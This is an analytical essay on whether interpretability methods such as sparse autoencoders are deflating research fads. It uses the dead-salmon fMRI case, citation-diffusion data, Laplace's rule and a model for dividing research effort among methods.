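The paper takes its title from an experiment in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from the oxygen level of the blood. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes. Testing each of these at a significance level of 0.001 would give about 130 false positives. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found activity in the salmon's brain cavity and spine. The activity disappeared when the researchers made the correction.

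According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the salmon team estimated that between 25% and 40% of published fMRI studies did not use the correction when the team presented its poster, and 10% did not by the time the experiment won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found that 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017 reported corrected statistics. Several journals had issued guidelines in the meantime, so the salmon may have caused only part of the change.

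The reform was also incomplete. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 152 papers that cited the 2009 article to justify their statistical threshold. Of these, 78 used uncorrected thresholds, mostly without giving a reason. Later studies found that common analysis procedures inflated the number of false positives, and that research groups given the same data and question reached different results. The editorial *Fostering reproducible fMRI research* (2017) acknowledged that the exact relationship between the fMRI signal and neural activity was still unknown.

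Brain imaging produced plausible output where there was nothing to find, gave results that depended on the analyst, and left a basic question of validity open. Research in the field still continued and its methods improved, so these signs do not reliably mean that a field is finished.

The salmon problem was easier to fix than most interpretability problems because a well-known correction removed the false result completely. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies the same kind of remedy to SAEs. It uses false-discovery-rate control, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. But controlling false positives cannot determine which of two equally accurate dictionaries is right.

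### Cases chosen because something went wrong

All four cases are in the comparison because researchers had to withdraw or weaken their claims. They can therefore suggest how often the signs appear in waves that deflate, but not how often they appear in waves that do not. A forecaster needs both:

$$\frac{P(\text{deflates}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{holds up}\mid\text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{deflates})}{P(\text{holds up})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{deflates})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{holds up})}$$

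Suppose that half of all research waves deflate and that a warning sign appears in 95% of those. If the sign also appears in 60% of the waves that hold up, seeing it raises the probability of deflation from 50% to 61%. If it appears in only 10% of the waves that hold up, the probability rises to 90%.

Some healthy lines of research have shown similar signs. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a satirical song about interpretability, Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who warned in August 2024 about the rush to SAEs, gives the example of post-training, the further training that developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text. Some papers reported that apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data and added little to the original model, while others reported the opposite. Researchers did not declare a crisis and continued to make progress.

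Potts (2025) also recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Potts picked these examples because they ended well, so they are no more representative than the four cases.

*Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by following 28,504 subfields of biomedicine, whether or not they did well. It recorded a collapse when a subfield's two-year change in citations was among the worst 0.5% of all the changes measured. This happened to 4,480 subfields, or 16%.

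One warning sign was low diffusion, meaning that most of a paper's citations came from people close to its authors in the scientific collaboration network. For example, a 2002 paper on heart stem cells received 55% of its citations within five years, and they did not spread to more distant groups. The research group behind it later had more than 30 papers retracted. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12% of its citations in its first five years, but it spread widely and contributed to work that won a Nobel Prize.

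| Diffusion among scientists | Subfields that had not collapsed by age 20 |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 77.5% |
| Middle | 86.3% |
| Highest tenth | 90.9% |

Collapse was about two and a half times as common in the lowest tenth of subfields as in the highest, but fewer than a quarter of those in the lowest tenth had collapsed by age 20.

Low diffusion resembles the last sign in the table, since a method that stays within a close group may also escape outside criticism. That sign has the least support in the four cases, while low diffusion has good evidence from elsewhere. However, that evidence concerns sudden falls in citations, which are a different outcome from weakened claims, and nobody appears to have measured diffusion for SAE research.

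### Hindsight and shared researchers

Warning signs are easy to find in hindsight. Alain and Bengio's 2016 result is in the table only because later researchers showed why it mattered. A fairer test would apply the signs to a method whose future is still uncertain.

Causal methods, which change a network's activations to find out what its parts do, are a good candidate for a false alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which these methods produced explanations for random networks. Potts, who works on causal methods, accepts the danger but reports that the structure they find in random networks does not generalise to new examples. If the main claims for causal methods hold up over the next few years, the first sign in the table will have been a false alarm.

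The cases also share researchers and tests. Adebayo led the 2018 saliency tests and both user studies, and is the last author of the Steerling-8B paper. Belinkov reviewed probing research and helped to show that networks encode properties they do not need. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, echoes the title of the saliency paper. When a test exposes flaws in one method, researchers try it on the next, which partly explains why the methods fail in similar ways.

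One standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the outcomes of $n$ cases have an average correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With three cases and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.5. Nobody knows the real correlation.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) describes the same problem with scientific agreement in general. Scientists who share data, methods and collaborators trust each other's work more, but their agreement adds less evidence. This applies to both the earlier enthusiasm for SAEs and the disappointment with them in 2025.

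### What Laplace's rule gives

Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record into a probability. If something happened in $s$ of $n$ cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any case was observed.

| Past cases | Outcome | Record | Probability for the next case |
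|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, probing, SAEs | Researchers scaled down their claims | 3 of 3 | 4/5 |
| Saliency, probing, SAEs | Researchers abandoned the method | 0 of 3 | 1/5 |
| Saliency, probing | Researchers scaled down their claims | 2 of 2 | 3/4 |
| Saliency, probing | Researchers abandoned the method | 0 of 2 | 1/4 |

The first two rows use the same history and do not contradict each other. A new interpretability method would have an 80% chance of losing some of its claims and a 20% chance of being abandoned, so whether such methods "usually fail" depends on which outcome counts as failure. The last two rows are for forecasting what will happen to SAEs from the older cases alone.

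These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2 for either outcome. After three deflations in three cases, there is a 5% chance that the underlying rate of deflation is below 47%. If the three cases count as only 1.5 independent ones, the estimate falls from 0.80 to about 0.71 for deflation and rises from 0.20 to about 0.29 for abandonment.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a case. If a case is a whole line of research, adversarial defences are only one, and nobody has abandoned it. If each published defence is a case, the thirteen hand-picked defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke give an estimate of 14/15 for deflation.

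Saturation differs from both outcomes and matters more to someone allocating money or researchers. Applying Laplace's rule to saturation would first require judging whether, say, the tenth year of saliency research was worth the money and time spent on it. No comparable judgements exist for the older cases.

### Dividing effort among methods

Potts accepts that a strong enough mathematical argument could justify investing heavily in a method before there is much evidence. The argument for SAEs was weaker, because keeping few latents active makes the reconstruction imperfect, and even a perfect reconstruction would not identify a unique dictionary. Potts therefore thinks the rational response would have been "a diversified portfolio across the field".

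Uncertainty alone does not justify spreading effort. If every extra researcher added as much as the previous one, everyone should work on the most promising method, however doubtful its prospects. The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose method $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of working and, if it works, produces a value of $\sqrt{n_i}$ when $n_i$ people work on it. The expected value is then

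$$\sum_i p_i\sqrt{n_i}$$

and it is highest when the number of people on each method is proportional to $p_i^2$.

With 100 people and two methods whose chances are 0.6 and 0.3, the best split is 80 and 20. The expected value is 6.7, compared with 6.0 if everyone works on the better method. If a warning sign halves the better method's chance to 0.3, the best split becomes 50 and 50. Under these assumptions, even a serious warning justifies moving only some of the people.

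The calculation changes if a method needs a large minimum investment. Potts estimates that training the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in compute, excluding the cost of running the language models or storing their activations. Many small groups, each with a fraction of that budget, could not have produced the same collection working separately.

A portfolio also gives little protection if all its methods can fail for the same reason. SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all assume that a sparse dictionary can describe a network faithfully enough to explain it. Dividing researchers among the three leaves most of that shared risk in place, and adding a method that does not depend on sparsity would reduce it more.

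People who recommend a change of research direction often favour a particular alternative. Hendrycks promotes representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. Potts works on causal interventions, and Madsen and colleagues build concepts into models from the start. Their criticisms of SAEs may be correct, but their alternatives need the same null tests and baselines.

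Many of these tests take little effort compared with years of designing variants. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some null tests need only a single pass through the network. Testing SAEs on a random network takes more compute because it requires training a new SAE, but comparisons on practical tasks need not be expensive. Potts says AxBench took a few months and a very small budget to create, and that a company such as Anthropic could afford a new version every week. Potts also thinks benchmarks help people without influential backers get their work noticed, although they can encourage researchers to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones.

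The disagreement about how much to invest in interpretability overall is harder to resolve. Hendrycks and Hiscott would plan as if mechanistic interpretability will not work. Potts says anyone responsible for assessing a model's risks today should rely mainly on large-scale attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but also invest in interpretability for the long term. Potts expects behavioural tests to become less adequate as models enter higher-stakes settings.

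agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, argues that the turn away from SAEs was an overcorrection, despite having found them no help in the author's own research. The post suggests trying many new designs, such as using earlier tokens to choose which latents should be active, or training that choice by reinforcement learning. Another round of variants would repeat one of the signs in the table unless researchers could tell whether the new designs were better. Chanin found that few standard scores can separate closely related SAEs, so a large change in design has a better chance of producing a measurable result than another small one.
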